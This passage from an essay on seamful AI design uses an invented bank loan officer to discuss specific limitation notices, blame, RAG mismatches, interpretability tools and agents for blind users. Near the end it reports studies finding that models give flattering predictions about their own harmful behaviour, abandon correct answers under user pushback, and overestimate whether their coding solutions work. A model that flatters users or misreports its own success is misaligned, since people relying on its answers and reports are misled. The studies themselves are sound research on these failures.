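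The information could also have been useful to people other than doctors. A hospital committee might read it once before buying a tool, and a technician might check it after a run of strange alerts. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

Developers may keep providing source attributes voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them in contracts. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), commenters on the proposal warned that providers would have to check software themselves and negotiate to keep features, some of which might return as paid extras. Large hospital systems can probably negotiate for this information more easily than small clinics. Deng and colleagues found that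 even the prospect of regulation leads companies to invest in responsible AI, so the delay in Europe and the withdrawal in the United States also weaken that incentive.

### Does a notice shift the blame?

Even an honest notice could harm the person who reads it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

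One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. People blamed the operators for an accident that the control room's design had helped cause.

A participant in the co-design study used the same image favourably, comparing the process to "designing a car with a crumple zone". The objection is that the loan officer could become the crumple zone. An officer who accepts a wrong rejection can say that the software misled her, but if it showed a notice, the bank can reply that it warned her. A notice such as "This software can make mistakes, and you are responsible for the final decision" protects the bank without giving Nadia any information she can use.

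The best reply is that users are already blamed. Nadia has to answer for Ahmed's rejection whether or not she knows about the old limit. Participants said that users often assume they are at fault and the AI is right, and that knowing the AI's limits would help them contest it. A notice specific enough to state that the software still applies the 2020 limit also records that the bank knew this, so the bank can hardly claim later that the mistake was entirely Nadia's.

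This reply is convincing only if the notice identifies a fault and gives the user a practical way to respond. "Officers must ensure that decisions comply with current rules" puts the whole burden on Nadia. A fairer version would be, "The bank has not yet corrected the limit on active loans. Send rejected applicants with four or five loans for manual underwriting." Here the bank admits that the problem is its fault and authorises her to act.

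### What users need in order to refuse

Nadia needs the authority to overrule the software on her own, or with approval that her manager routinely gives. The bank also shouldn't count justified overrides against her in a performance review. Some of the Canadian therapists knew when their note-writing tool was unsuitable but lacked this freedom.

She also needs time for manual reviews. In the earlier invented batch of 1,000 applications, 60 rejected applicants had four or five active loans. If manual underwriting takes 40 minutes per application, reviewing them all takes 40 hours, or about one officer's working week. If a bank displays the notice but keeps the same daily targets, officers have to choose between meeting the targets and reviewing these applicants properly. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to give overseers "necessary support", but doesn't specify how much time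 that includes.

Finally, she needs recourse, meaning someone who must respond when she reports a fault and who can correct the software or suspend its use. Without this, officers could spend years working around the same mistake. Rejected applicants need recourse too, because a notice that appears in 2023 does not help people the software wrongly rejected in 2022. The bank should find those applications and offer to reconsider them.

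A bank can partly check whether its officers are able to act on a notice by counting how many flagged rejections they overrule. In the invented batch, 50 of the 60 flagged rejections were wrong. If officers overrule only five of the 60, the bank should ask them why before blaming them for ignoring the notice.

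## Can seams be shown for language models and agents?

The lending software in the loan example has one job, so its builders had to assume something about the limit on active loans. The same language model, by contrast, may answer lending questions at a bank, draft clinical notes and help a pupil with homework, and its developer knows little about any of these settings. Developers also disclose little about their training data, so a bank usually can't tell which lending rules a model has learned, or from which country and year.

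Suppose that Nadia's bank buys an assistant that a software company has built on another company's language model. When Nadia asks a question, the assistant searches the bank's policy folder and sends the most relevant passages to the model along with her question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. She asks whether Ahmed, who has four active loans, can be considered for another, and the answer is no. In this invented example, any of four mismatches could be responsible:

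| Source | Assumption | Reality at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | General text about lending is a good guide to the rules | Much of it predates 2021 or comes from other countries |
| Prompt | Customers want a "no" whenever a case is unclear | The bank wants unclear cases to go to manual underwriting |
| Retrieved document | The folder contains only current policies | It also contains the 2020 policy |
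| Connected tool | The credit database lists only active loans | It still lists two loans that Ahmed repaid last month |

Nadia would see the same "no" in every case.

### Who can write the seam?

The developer of a general model may have made no assumption about loan limits. It can describe broad weaknesses, such as the date the training data end. The software company knows its own prompt and how the search ranks documents, but not what each customer keeps in its folder. The bank knows its folder and the current rules, but it can't inspect the model and may never see the prompt.

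The bank is therefore best placed to write most notices, using information from the other two companies. Disclosure duties can make those companies share what they know, but not the contents of a folder they have never seen. The bank also has to ask its officers how they work. In the Canadian clinical-notes pilot, the centre overlooked how its therapists took notes, even though it had built one of the models itself.

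### Explaining a model from the outside

Ehsan and Riedl argued in 2024 that explanations of language models should move outside the model. In their example, a high-school student named Nadeem asked Ehsan in 2023 whether he could use ChatGPT for homework. Ehsan tested it by asking for a summary of a paper he had co-written. The summary contained invented author names and listed three dimensions in the paper's framework instead of two. Even Ehsan nearly missed the extra dimension.

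They argue that users can't inspect the best-known models because these run on company servers. Even with access, most people couldn't make sense of a model's hundreds of billions of numbers. A readable summary might not be useful either, because knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would not have helped Nadeem use ChatGPT better. They conclude that explanations should give people information they can act on, such as seams or records of colleagues' decisions.

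They also suggest probing a model with software that breaks the user's question into simpler ones whose answers are easier to check. Wrong answers to these would be a reason to doubt the main answer. The software could ask Nadia's assistant which document states the limit and when the bank last changed it. An answer of "2020" would alert her that the limit might be wrong.

The third step is the strongest because it would still apply if companies opened their models to everyone. But one useless fact about one neuron doesn't show that all internal information is useless. Ehsan and Riedl also claim that AI systems can't take account of events outside their training data. That claim has become weaker, since an assistant with search can look up current rules, although the seam may then lie in what it retrieves.

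### Looking inside a model with PatchLens

PatchLens, the browser tool by Lincroft and colleagues, tests whether ordinary users can learn from a model's internals. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a list of numbers for every token. A final step turns the last layer's numbers into scores for possible next tokens. PatchLens applies this step to the earlier layers too, a technique called the logit lens. It displays the results in a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell shows the token with the highest score at that point.

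PatchLens also lets users copy an internal state from one prompt to another. For example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the same prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome". If a user drags the right cell from the first prompt's grid onto the second's, PatchLens reruns the model with the copied state, and the model predicts "Paris" for the Colosseum. This technique, called activation patching, shows that the copied state was enough to change the answer, but not that the model stores the information only there.

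Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people without formal AI training to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive tutorial on how language models are built.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on 13 knowledge questions | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
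| Mentioned trouble operating the tool | 35% | 10% |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |

The knowledge result is inconclusive. PatchLens users scored 1.22 questions lower, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −2.78 to 0.34. They may have learned noticeably less with PatchLens and are unlikely to have learned much more. They rated their own understanding slightly higher despite their lower scores, though that difference could be due to chance.

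The study weakens Ehsan and Riedl's claim that people would not understand an opened model, since beginners ran their own experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model. It doesn't show that running such experiments helps people use a chatbot, because no participant had to decide whether to trust a reply. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on that question. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the right ones. But Clerc and others found that a two-hour workshop helped students judge answers.

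PatchLens places its seam between the chat window and the model's computation, so it might show Nadia where in the model the word "three" first appears, but not that the limit is outdated because the regulation has changed. It also works only with models whose parameters are public, and it leaves out the prompt, retrieved documents and tools that a finished product adds.

### Interfaces that answer a different question

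A what-if interface lets an analyst move sliders to see how, for example, more advertising would change predicted sales. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave each of three language models 150 questions in plain English and asked it to program such interfaces from them. People had recorded what each question meant, including its goal, its constraints and the part of the data it concerned.

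The program failed to run for 20.7% of questions with GPT-5, 44.7% with GPT-4o and 17.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the interfaces that ran, between 35.5% and 81.9%, depending on the model, got at least one part of the question wrong. Even if one model had both the lowest failure rate and the lowest mismatch rate, only 53% of its interfaces (0.827 × 0.645) would have run and matched the question. An automated judge scored the matches and agreed with human scoring on 90% of a sample of 40. All three models now have successors, which may do better.

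One question was how much paid views and Google impressions would have to rise for sales to exceed $950,000, considering only weeks with fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions in one division. GPT-5's interface had working sliders and charts, and showed that the target was out of reach, with sales of at most $933,027. But the code had trained its prediction model on all of the division's weeks and tried only small increases. The researchers' own system found increases that led to predicted sales of $1,253,612. This figure is also only a prediction, but a manager who believed GPT-5's interface might have dropped a realistic goal.

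This is a seam in a loose sense, because the program's assumptions do not fit the analyst's question. But the model makes new assumptions each time it writes a program, so no team could list them on a Reflection Card in advance. A general notice could warn that goals and constraints are often wrong, but the analyst would still have to read the code to check them.

In Gathani and colleagues' system, the model instead starts by writing a short specification of the goal, the constraints and the data to use. Ordinary software then builds the interface from the specification by fixed rules. If the specification leaves out the limit on affiliate impressions, a reader can see this before using the interface. The specification is in effect a list of the assumptions behind each output, which seems a better form of seamful design for generated software than a fixed card.

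Three models wrote 1,215 of these specifications, and 52% were correct. After people identified the type of error in each faulty one, the models' repairs raised this to 80%, although some repairs introduced new errors. When the models judged on their own whether a specification contained an error, they were right only 64% of the time. The researchers did not test whether ordinary analysts can read a specification and spot the mistake.

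### Assumptions that fail blind users

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps, such as finding and booking a ride. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collected 778 examples of tasks from 417 publications on assistance for blind and low-vision people. They argue that developers typically build agents on three assumptions that fail for these users:

| Assumption | Why it fails | What a notice could do |
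|---|---|---|
| Verification: users can quickly check the output, often by looking | A blind pedestrian can't look to confirm that a crossing is clear | Very little, if it only says to check |
| Error tolerance: users can see mistakes and try again | Nobody can safely test a wrong dose or a dangerous route | Advise against using the agent for that task |
| Shared context: the user and the agent perceive the same scene | The user depends on the agent's description | Say what the camera missed, such as half of a label |

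Blind users already know that they can't see the crossing, so it is the builders who need to learn about the seam, as in the Thai clinics. But users don't know whether the agent has enough evidence for its current answer. Hu and colleagues therefore propose that when a dosage is blurred, a medication reader should ask for another photograph or refer the user to a pharmacist. Such messages need to be short, because a long spoken warning can distract someone walking near traffic.

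The 778 examples show which tasks researchers have studied, not how often agents fail at them. Hu and colleagues also have not yet validated their design framework. But their objection to the verification assumption doesn't depend on these numbers. It also applies to the usual advice to check an AI's answers, which doesn't help people who have no way to check them.

### A sample notice

*Engineering Trust, Creating Vulnerability* (2025) describes how disclaimers in chat interfaces have become less visible and now present limits as ordinary. A line such as "AI can make mistakes" is no more use to Nadia than any other general warning. The bank could write a more specific notice for its invented assistant:

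> **Check the date of the policy**
>
> We expected the policy folder to contain only current rules. It also contains the 2020 lending policy, which we keep for complaints about old decisions. The assistant sometimes uses that policy's limit of three active loans. The limit has been five since 2021.
>
> Open the document linked below the answer. If it is the 2020 policy, or if there is no link, use the current lending policy instead. You do not need a manager's approval.
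>
> *Last tested on October 1, 2026, with version 12 of the assistant.*

The notice supports actionability because it gives Nadia a check that takes seconds and a next step. It supports contestability because she can show the date and the later rule as evidence to a colleague who trusts the assistant. It also supports appropriation, since an officer handling a complaint about a 2020 decision could ask the assistant for the old limit.

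The notice could still fail if the assistant links to the current policy but takes the number from the old one, because the date would wrongly reassure Nadia. Asking officers to compare the answer with the linked passage would catch this but take longer. The bank should also ask the software company to exclude old policies from ordinary searches, which would make the notice unnecessary.

### Keeping notices up to date

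The statement about the folder stays true until someone changes the folder, but the statement that the assistant sometimes uses the old limit could become false as soon as the software company switches models. The bank can ask for a fixed version, but only while the model's developer offers it. Gathani and colleagues had this problem when the provider retired the version of Claude Sonnet 4 they had used for their specifications.

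An outdated notice can do harm. If the new model always picks the current policy, officers waste time on checks and may distrust correct answers. If it has a new fault, the old notice leads them to check for the wrong problem.

The bank should therefore keep the questions that exposed each seam and run them again before every update. Hu and colleagues propose similar tests for assistive agents, with a way to return to the previous version if safety gets worse. If 20 independent test questions produce no answers based on the old limit, that is weak grounds for removing a notice, because the model could still use the old limit in up to 14% of its answers to such questions, at 95% confidence. With 100 questions, that figure falls to 3%. These tests can't find new seams, so users have to report those.

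### Can a model describe its own limits?

Notices would be easier to maintain if each new model could write its own. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, comparing their predictions about their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

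| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with actual behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that predictions rose and fell exactly in line with behaviour, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The models' answers about themselves seem to reflect general knowledge of AI assistants. The answers were also flattering, with estimates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for the model itself than for a generic agent. A team would learn more about its model from other models' test results than from asking the model itself. Training a model on records of its behaviour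 helped in narrow cases but also changed that behaviour, so the model's new description of itself partly matched how it had behaved before the training.

Agents are also poor at estimating whether they have succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks. A second agent using the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

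| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar gap halfway through long tasks, when agents' average confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%. Newer models may not solve the problem, because *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that although most models could predict their successes better than chance, newer and larger ones were generally no better at it, with Claude models an exception.

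Asking for specific faults works somewhat better. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, the agents rated 45% of failed solutions at least 70% likely to work, down from 72%. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions about equally, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. In one case, though, a reviewer correctly pointed out that new code requested a piece of data but never included it in the output. A person can check a claim like that much more easily than a general statement about a model's limits.

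Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *LADDER* that models can accurately report performance information they are given but struggle to assess themselves from experience. The bank should therefore test the assistant and add the results to its prompt. If Nadia then asks whether she can rely on an answer about loan limits, the assistant can give her the test results instead of guessing. Whoever updates the notice would also have to update the prompt.
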